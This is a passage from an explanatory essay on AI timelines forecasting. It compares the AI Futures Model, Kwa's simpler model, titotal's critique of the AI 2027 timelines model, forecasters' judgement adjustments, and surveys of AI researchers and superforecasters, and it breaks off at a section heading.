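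The August version links the leading AI developer's revenue to capability instead of time. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so the two trends imply tenfold revenue growth a year. If data centre construction slows, or AI speeds up research, the index will rise at a different rate and the revenue forecast will change with it. The modellers then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder.

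Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion a year now and would earn $1 trillion a year when it has an Automated Coder. It would reach that threshold in 12 months if its revenue grew tenfold a year, or in about 15 months if it grew sixfold. If the right threshold is $10 trillion, those times double. A tenfold error in the threshold therefore shifts the forecast by a year or more, and such an error is easy to make because no company has sold anything like an Automated Coder.

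Past growth rates are also hard to interpret. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic made up a larger share of the total. Some of Anthropic's growth may come from taking customers from competitors, which can't continue once it has most of the market.

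Revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on each query. The modellers allow for this by assuming that growth will slow to between 5- and 7-fold a year. An AI company could also use an Automated Coder internally for months before selling it, so revenue could still be well below the threshold when the milestone arrives.

### Weighting the three trends

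Each forecaster gives each method a weight, and the model combines the results into a mixture. Suppose someone gives uplift a weight of 50%, and time horizon and revenue 25% each. If the probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 is 60% using uplift, 50% using time horizon and 40% using revenue, the combined probability is 52.5%. When the methods disagree, the mixture includes early dates from one and late dates from another, so it can be wider than any single method's forecast.

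Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead give uplift the most weight. They think the value it needs to reach is clearer, and that the gain from AI comes closer than time horizon to growing exponentially with effective compute. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and a more direct test of coding than revenue is.

With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods give nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, and he took the methods' agreement as a reason to be more confident. Combining identical distributions gives the same distribution, so the mixture doesn't reflect this added confidence, and he narrowed his forecast slightly by hand.

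How much he should narrow his distribution depends on how correlated the methods' errors are. Three equally uncertain estimates with independent errors would justify a distribution about 42% narrower than any one of them. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only about 7%.

The three methods' forecasts are probably highly correlated. All three use the same projection of effective compute to turn a capability level into a date, so an error in the projection moves them all in the same direction. One person also chose the required time horizon, uplift and revenue. A forecaster who already expects the Automated Coder around 2028 may find values that lead to 2028 more plausible, even without calculating the dates they imply. The modellers acknowledge that they may have been biased in this way. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland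 saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

The differences between forecasters also suggest that who chose the inputs matters more than which trend they extrapolated. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. These medians include adjustments made after the model had run, but they still differ far more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods. A better test would give each trend to a different forecaster, who would choose the required value without knowing the others' choices.

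### Extrapolating taste

None of the three trends measures research taste. Halstead listed this as a gap in August, when early TasteVal results had shown Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on the test's tasks. He argued that if human-level taste is closer than the modellers thought, human-level coding probably is too. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because TasteVal has a separate AI do the coding. In the AI Futures Model, the taste slope barely affects when the Automated Coder arrives, so a taste trend is more useful for forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

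The simplest version of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes that research taste keeps improving at the recent, faster pace, with no further acceleration from automation. It puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they include uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028 for the same milestone.

A rough calculation shows how much the taste forecast depends on METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. Suppose AI's research taste was at the 25th percentile of human researchers in September 2026, and each year of progress at the old pace adds 2.3 standard deviations, Lifland's August figure. AI has to gain about 3.8 standard deviations to match the best researcher in a thousand. If progress is now twice as fast, that takes until July 2027. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speedup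 from 1.3x to 3x, which puts the date anywhere from December 2027 (at 1.3x) to April 2027 (at 3x).

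## Detailed models and simple ones

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its modellers had to guess many of them. Thomas Kwa's simpler model, from February 2026, has 8. He built it partly because he found the larger one hard to understand, and it took him about 15 hours. His model gives similar dates for the automation of AI research, but it can't forecast takeoff.

Leaving factors out of a model can also cause large errors. The timelines model released with *AI 2027* did not include diminishing returns or the compute that experiments need, and its forecast moved by years once the modellers added them.

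### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's model tracks software efficiency and the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ H)^v

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the automated share of tasks. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β is again how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

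The second equation is a logistic curve. Plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, f rises in an S-shape from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1, so AI never automates 100% of tasks. The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks grows as a power of effective compute. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, each doubling of effective compute raises the ratio by about 28%. Going from 50% to 90% automation then takes about 520 times as much effective compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 930 times as much.

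Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the work so quickly that human labour is always the bottleneck. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time evenly between 100 tasks. If AI takes over 25 of them, the researchers can put all their time into the other 75, so the work goes 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. If AI takes over half, the work goes twice as fast. In general, if AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast.

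Research as a whole speeds up much less, because it also needs compute. With α at about 0.21, the middle of the range, doubling labour makes software progress only 16% faster. Even 99% automation makes it about 2.6 times as fast.

### Ranges and results

METR's research note describes the inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
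| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software improvements (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
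| Compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

The median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. By 2035, most runs have software efficiency between 1,000 and 10 million times today's, and research output between 300 and 3,000 times today's.

A single run with every range set to its midpoint gives roughly the same date:

| Start of year | Tasks automated | Speedup of labour | Compute | Software efficiency |
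|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1.6x | 1x | 1x |
| 2028 | 77% | 4x | 7x | 20x |
| 2030 | 94% | 17x | 35x | 310x |
| 2033 | 99% | 95x | 265x | 7,000x |

Most of the progress in this run comes from compute. By the start of 2035, research output has grown about 600-fold. More compute accounts for a factor of about 110, further automation for 3, and extra staff for 1.8. Kwa's model includes the feedback loop from AI to AI research, but his date for 99% automation barely depends on it. If automation beyond today's level did nothing to speed up research, the run would reach 99% only about nine months later.

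This also explains why β and 1/v moved the date most in his sensitivity analysis, while labour's share of the returns had little effect. Lowering labour's share gives more weight to compute, which is growing quickly anyway. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median to 2034. Slower automation delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, meaning effective compute has to grow 37-fold to take AI from 50% to 73% of tasks.

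Neither parameter is easy to measure. In the comments on METR's note, Kwa gave an example in which AI could do at most 20% of the tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. That implies a 1/v of at most about 2.9 if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in his model, but 4.3 if it grows 45-fold, as he assumed in the example. A forecaster who combined 4.3 from one measure of effective compute with 13-fold growth from another would push the date well past 2036. The 37.5% came from an estimate that AI gave programmers a 1.6x uplift. One of the AI Futures modellers replied that the uplift should have been 1.8x, which lowers 1/v from 2.9 to 2.2.

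### How much survives simplification

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The two models give fairly similar dates. Kwa treats 95% automation of AI research as roughly equivalent to full automation of coding in the larger model. The midpoint run above reaches 95% in spring 2030, and the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's parameters, had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. But the models aren't independent. Kwa's compute projection after 2030 imitates the one in the AI Futures Model, and his result depends mostly on compute. The agreement shows that many of the 33 parameters have little effect on the date, but it is weak evidence that the date is right.

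The model's probabilities are less reliable than its median. One of the AI Futures modellers called Kwa's model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was more uncertain. The high probability comes from the hard limits on the model's parameter ranges. With today's automated share, 1/v and β all at their most pessimistic values and the other parameters at their midpoints, the model still reaches 99% automation in about 2045. It contains no runs in which the last few per cent of tasks are unusually hard to automate or AI runs short of training data.

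A reader of the note added stronger bottlenecks between tasks and expected the forecast to change greatly, but found a delay of only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute affected the forecast much more. A backtest could help choose the shape, but Kwa thinks one probably isn't feasible yet, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Why the simple model can't forecast takeoff

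Kwa left out three mechanisms that can produce a fast takeoff. In his model, research taste has no separate variable, AI never automates all of the research, and capabilities don't grow faster than exponentially unless their inputs do. He regards early research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding, and he ignores the superhuman taste that would come later.

When f is close to 1, the speedup of labour grows roughly as effective compute to the power v. Improvements in software therefore multiply the pace of research by S^(αv), while the increasing difficulty of further improvements multiplies it by S^(−β). Progress can accelerate on a fixed supply of compute only if αv is greater than β. This never happens within Kwa's ranges, where the highest value of αv is about 0.23 and the lowest value of β is 0.3.

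In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding condition is m > β, where m is how quickly taste improves with effective compute. The model's original median for m was about 0.25, compared with an αv of 0.07 at Kwa's midpoints. A software-only acceleration in the AI Futures Model depends on taste, so Kwa's result is not evidence against one. Kwa says that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

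Leaving out taste may also matter before takeoff. By late 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. To get that speedup from labour alone in Kwa's model, AI would have to be doing about 92% of the research tasks with α at its midpoint, or 78% with α at its maximum. In the midpoint run, AI does only 59% of them by the end of 2026. Automation may be ahead of Kwa's schedule, or labour may matter more than he assumed. AI may also be helping people choose better experiments, which his equations can't represent. The estimate covers one company and is very uncertain, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

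### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch for their views. The model didn't generate the story in *AI 2027*. Lifland told Filan (2026), in the AXRP podcast episode *50*, that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, and that changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work.

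The model came in two versions. The first extrapolated time horizon from 15 minutes, the length of task that the best public AI could then complete 80% of the time. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, about 16 doublings away. That would take 73 months if every doubling took 4.5 months, or 37 months if each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each of these possibilities a 45% chance and put the remaining 10% on doublings that slow down. The model then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about a month because companies have better AIs than they release, and shortened the remaining time to reflect AI's help with research.

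The second version started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It then added a separate delay for each thing the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's medians for these delays add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its accelerating curve. The original version included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, and little evidence supported it over other values or kinds of curve. The curve also reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

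The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach ten working years from three starting points, before any speedup from AI research:

| Starting time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 118 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings but delays the accelerating curve by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried this in the actual code, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Since the forecast hardly responds to how capable AI is now, its date must come from the first doubling time and the 10%.

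titotal also showed how little the historical data could do to choose between curves. METR had published 11 data points. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted them almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story about why some of the points deserved more weight than others. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to the mid-2030s, and on one curve, which levelled off at ten hours, it never arrived.

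Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI had made AI research well over 1.5 times as fast in 2025 as in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3% to 30%. titotal attributed the mismatch to an unjustified equation for how AI's help grows over time.

The RE-Bench part had worse problems. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but they chose its ceiling by judgement and set it well above the score whose date they were trying to predict. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly levelled off and never reached that score. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve anyway, but a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand.

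### What the modellers conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo (December 2025) gave the fullest answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and said they liked that part of the critique. They conceded that the RE-Bench step was largely pointless and dropped it from their next model. They also apologised for a widely shared time-horizon graph that didn't come from the model and contained an error.

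The backward run had led titotal to a real bug. The model needed a value for AI's help halfway between the present, when AI made research 1.1 times as fast, and the superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5 times as fast. The code took the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the gain from AI, meaning the multiplier minus 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code therefore greatly overestimated AI's contribution in the years before full automation. Correcting this delayed the median by about nine months. It also made the accelerating curve fit past time horizons much better, though Lifland admitted that this was partly luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

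Lifland argued that titotal had changed the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a doubling time of 4.5 months describes an AI with a 15-minute horizon, and a weaker AI should start with a longer doubling time. He is right. If the curve passes through 15 minutes with a 4.5-month doubling time, an AI with a one-second horizon starts with a doubling time of almost 13 months and needs 118 months, instead of 42, to reach a horizon of ten working years. But this correction is not evidence for the 10%.

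Lifland defended the accelerating curve and said he should have given it more than 45%, for reasons connected with the wider dispute over time horizon. He was less sure of the formula, which has substantial acceleration from the start. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he expected such acceleration to begin only at tasks lasting weeks or months. He tried other functions but found none that was about as simple and fit better, so he kept the formula and lowered its median from 10% to 8%.

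titotal and Lifland also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI timelines, since even someone who starts law school is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. Lifland thought an imperfect model combined with intuition was a better guide than intuition alone. This is a reasonable case for building the model, but readers then need to know which numbers are guesses. The project added a notice saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

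### A five-year shift

The modellers had made one large correction before titotal's critique appeared. The original model treated a lasting 2x speedup from AI as a lasting doubling of the growth rate of software efficiency, so the lead over a world without the speedup would have kept growing forever. With diminishing returns, the growth rate doubles at first but then falls back. If β is 0.315, the AI Futures Model's value, software efficiency eventually ends up about nine times higher than it would have been without the speedup.

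Adding diminishing returns in May 2025 delayed the median of the time-horizon version by 13 months. This and smaller changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the bug moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The AI Futures Model, released that December, replaced the old structure altogether. To find out why its dates were later, the modellers compared single runs with Lifland's median parameters. The old time-horizon model, with the accelerating curve, gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. They attributed the difference as follows:

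| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row includes diminishing returns, the bug, and a less optimistic view of how much partly capable AIs help, so it overlaps with the earlier repairs to the old model. If the old model used a constant doubling time, the gap between the two models would be a little over three years instead of five.

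Some newspapers simplified the change, reporting that the forecasters had predicted 2027 and then changed their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the single most likely year in the old forecast, while the later date came from a run with median parameters. These two figures can differ by years under the same assumptions.

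About three of the five years came from how the model represented research, and only about two from different inputs. The modellers said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. (Whether the forecasters' own judgement had allowed for errors in the old equations is a separate question.)

The repaired model may still be further from the true date than the original. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the original median of August 2027 was much closer than the repaired model's December 2031. The original model overestimated early AIs, but this error probably offset other assumptions that were too pessimistic, so correcting it alone could make the forecast worse even though it improved the equations.

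### Missing mechanisms and guessed parameters

titotal objected to the number of parameters as well as to their values. With 11 data points and between 6 and 14 parameters, a modeller can get almost any date and may build in the expected answer without noticing. Lifland agreed that simpler is better when all else is equal. But he argued that if he left out something important, he would have to adjust the result by intuition anyway, and readers can examine a number in a model more easily than an adjustment in someone's head.

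The *AI 2027* model provides support for both detailed and simple models. Leaving out diminishing returns was equivalent to setting β to zero, a value nobody had argued for, and almost any reasonable guess would have been better. The same is true of leaving out experiment compute. The RE-Bench step, on the other hand, made the model more complicated without adding much information. To start the simulation at a future date, the forecasters had to guess the date, AI's time horizon at that point, how quickly the horizon would be doubling, and how much AI would be speeding up research. Starting from the present would have let them use measurements for some of these.

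Forecasters using better equations can still disagree about the inputs. With the original benchmark version, Jurkovic's median was 2027, Lifland's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. So people using the same equations differed by about as much as the shift from the old model to the new one.

How much detail is worthwhile depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For the date of the Automated Coder, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the simple three-parameter coding-uplift formula gives similar results to the full AI Futures Model. Kwa's eight-parameter model leads to a similar conclusion. Most of the extra detail, including the half-dozen or so parameters for research taste, matters for takeoff, where there is less data to support it. But forecasters who leave taste out still have to guess about takeoff, because their model either doesn't cover it, like Kwa's, or treats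 taste as if it were ordinary labour.

A modeller can test whether a mechanism matters by running the model with and without it, as Lifland did for each of his changes in May 2025. The result can change when other parts of the model change. In May, revising the projections for compute and staff did not change the median of the time-horizon version. In the December comparison, slower growth in the same two inputs added about a year, probably because the superhuman coder now arrived late enough for the slowdown to matter.

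## Model outputs and expert judgement

Each AI Futures modeller publishes two forecasts, the model's output with their own parameters and their all-things-considered forecast. The two can differ by more than a year, and the difference comes entirely from judgement.

### What models and judgement are each good for

The date of the Automated Coder depends on chip supply, spending, staff numbers, the help that AI already gives and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Several of these affect each other, and few people can combine them reliably in their heads. A model does that and also shows which assumptions matter most. The modellers' best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better track record than intuition alone, but their examples are weak evidence. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's computing power to forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI),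 roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in the late 2020s. Their forecasts look good now, but Hans Moravec used the same method to forecast 2010 and later changed his forecast to 2040.

People can also replace one faulty part of an explicit model, which they cannot do with a date reached by general impression. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the premises in Cotra's 2020 report held up, but its date for AGI now looks about twenty years too late. Davidson's model used many of the same inputs and gave 2040 with his preferred values. Compute and algorithms improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same equations give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

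Forecasters can use judgement to weigh questions that the model leaves out, such as whether AI must learn continually from experience, or from far less data, before it can automate research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought these were the two most plausible limits on current methods, and he wouldn't have been surprised if researchers had covered only a small part of the distance to human level. But he also thought AI might automate research without overcoming either limit, for example by learning from thousands of deployed copies at once. A modeller could add a probability and a delay for each limit, but would have to estimate both using the same kind of judgement. Forecasters can also take private information into account, and Kokotajlo had some at the time that pointed to earlier dates.

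Expert judgement can include specific conditions for changing a forecast. Kokotajlo wrote down in advance that he would expect earlier dates if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later dates if it only doubled.

### Whether a model only restates its authors' beliefs

In a comment thread about the *AI 2027* timelines model, one critic objected that its inputs were intuitions nobody could reproduce, so readers couldn't tell whether the authors had chosen them to get a particular date. He argued that the result depended almost entirely on assuming that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially and that AI would increasingly speed up research. He wanted the authors to test both assumptions and present the results prominently.

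Lifland replied much as he did to titotal, saying that any forecast needs some guesses and that readers can at least examine published ones. He agreed that more testing would have been better, but expected it would have led to similar conclusions about AGI by 2027. Later corrections nearly halved the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which suggests the criticism had some merit.

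Another commenter accepted guessed inputs but objected to their precision. He argued that a forecaster with no reason to prefer 40 or 50 as a median should run the calculation with both and report a range of answers. This is good advice for research taste, where the three modellers' values fall on both sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the parameters precisely, and said he valued the work mainly for giving people a framework.

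Models can do more than restate beliefs, because their outputs can surprise the people who supply the inputs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. His model gave later dates than he had expected, and he mostly went with the model.

A larger example uses answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on mostly geopolitical questions, and 89 experts. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put these answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The model forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, estimating the compute required from scaling laws, which describe the regular way AI's errors shrink as training compute grows.

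| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' stated probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters expected spending to grow by only 11% a year. At that rate it takes 22 years to rise tenfold, compared with three and a half years at the top of Epoch AI's range. Even with this slow growth, their inputs produced a probability in the model 14 times as high as the 3.75% they stated. A superforecaster who thought transformative AI could only arrive in the way the model describes would have to give the model about a 7% chance of being right to arrive at 3.75%. For the experts, the equivalent figure is about 25%.

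The two probabilities aren't for quite the same event. The survey defined transformative AI as anything that makes world output exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a year, and someone can expect very capable AI without expecting that. The forecasters also never endorsed the model, and Epoch AI supplied the model's most important input, the compute requirement. So the gap could mean that the forecasters had good reasons to reject the model or that they had never worked out what their own expectations implied. The criticism that a model restates beliefs is stronger when one person chooses every input and can see the result.

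### How the modellers adjust

| Forecaster | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 | 60% |
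| Halstead, August 2026 | Nearly 90% by January 2035 | 80% |

Lifland chose the later date mainly to allow for undiscovered errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year, partly out of caution, then widened his forecast in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

A forecaster who distrusts a model, but has no reason to think it errs in one direction, should widen its distribution and leave the median alone. Suppose the model puts a milestone four years away, and the true wait is as likely to be half as long as twice as long. The median is still four years. To move it later, the forecaster needs a reason to think the undiscovered errors mostly make the model's dates too early. Lifland's reason was his experience with an earlier model, which had predicted a superhuman coder in December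 2028. He had forecast 2030 instead, and repairs to the model then moved its date later. But once a modeller has fixed those errors, adding the same number of years again would count them twice. Lifland allowed for this by making a smaller correction to the new model, which he thought was better tested.

Halstead thought the model was too confident. His two changes are equivalent to giving the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a second view, with a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. Stating the changes this way would let readers argue about how sceptical the second view should be.

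A shortage of data would be fairly easy to model. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and a separate variable for data could allow it to improve more slowly. It is harder to estimate how far synthetic data can make up for the shortage.

For takeoff, the largest omission is AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland raised his chance of a fast takeoff mainly for this reason. Davidson's model already includes AI that speeds up hardware research, so the AI Futures modellers could use the same mechanism. Halstead used a rough substitute, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For each run, he randomly limited the time between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI to two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited, with equal probability for each of the four options. This halves the probability of a takeoff longer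 than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years by three-quarters.

He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff time, which reduces the probability of a faster takeoff by a quarter. This allows for sequential steps that an idealised model may leave out. His example was retraining, which the model had only just begun to include. The minimum is reasonable if it covers other delays of that kind, but a forecaster who chose six months with retraining in mind would now be counting retraining twice.

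Evidence can also be counted twice when it enters both the model and the adjustment. In August, Kokotajlo cited the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* as a further reason for his forecast. That comparison includes revenue and coding uplift, two of the trends that already determine the model's date. He moved his median by only a month, so any double counting had little effect. Halstead's worry about AI's reliability carries a similar risk, since the uplift trend already reflects some of that unreliability.

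### Surveys of AI researchers

Most people who forecast AI don't use a model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

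An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differ by 69 years, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that machines would take over last, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

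The question format also affected the forecasts. Some researchers gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for particular years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The published medians also depend on how the analyst handles the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged them, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may not be the median researcher's own date.

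These researchers know the technology well, but they have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their forecasts also changed quickly. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier.

On takeoff, the median researcher gave about even odds that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median researcher gave only a 20% chance of dramatically faster progress, and a 10% chance of AI vastly better than people at all professions, within two years of machines being able to do every task. These answers give some support both to the view that AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion and to the view that they don't.

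### Forecasts that depend on test results

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put a more precise question to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median probability was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

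They then asked how the answers would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Almost all of the change would come from the superforecasters. The experts may have moved less because they already expected AI to reach that level. Both groups thought that beating humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would mean little, since many of them expected it to happen by 2027.

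The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among a different set of experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

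The pilot is too small to support much more than this. With eight experts, one changed answer can move the median noticeably, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one expert had a doctorate in computer science.

AI systems may soon make such studies cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, AIs tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", which METR's pilot relied on.

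### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance that in 2030 the panel would describe progress as "rapid", the scenario closest to what AI company leaders were predicting, and a 28% chance that it would choose "slow". These are forecasts of what panellists will say about progress, which may differ from the progress that actually occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error related to this framing.

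In the spring of 2026, the panel gave dates for AI that can outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% point is around 2057. The question was again when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, so a sceptical panel could delay the date.

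The same survey shows how unaided judgement can go wrong when forecasting even a simple trend. When it began, on 20 April, the best AI could complete 90-minute tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months until the end of the year, and that the doubling time then lengthens to roughly three years. The panel may have expected a sudden slowdown, but it seems more likely that the experts answered each question separately. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later found for the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours about five months after that report.

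Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

### Who has been right so far

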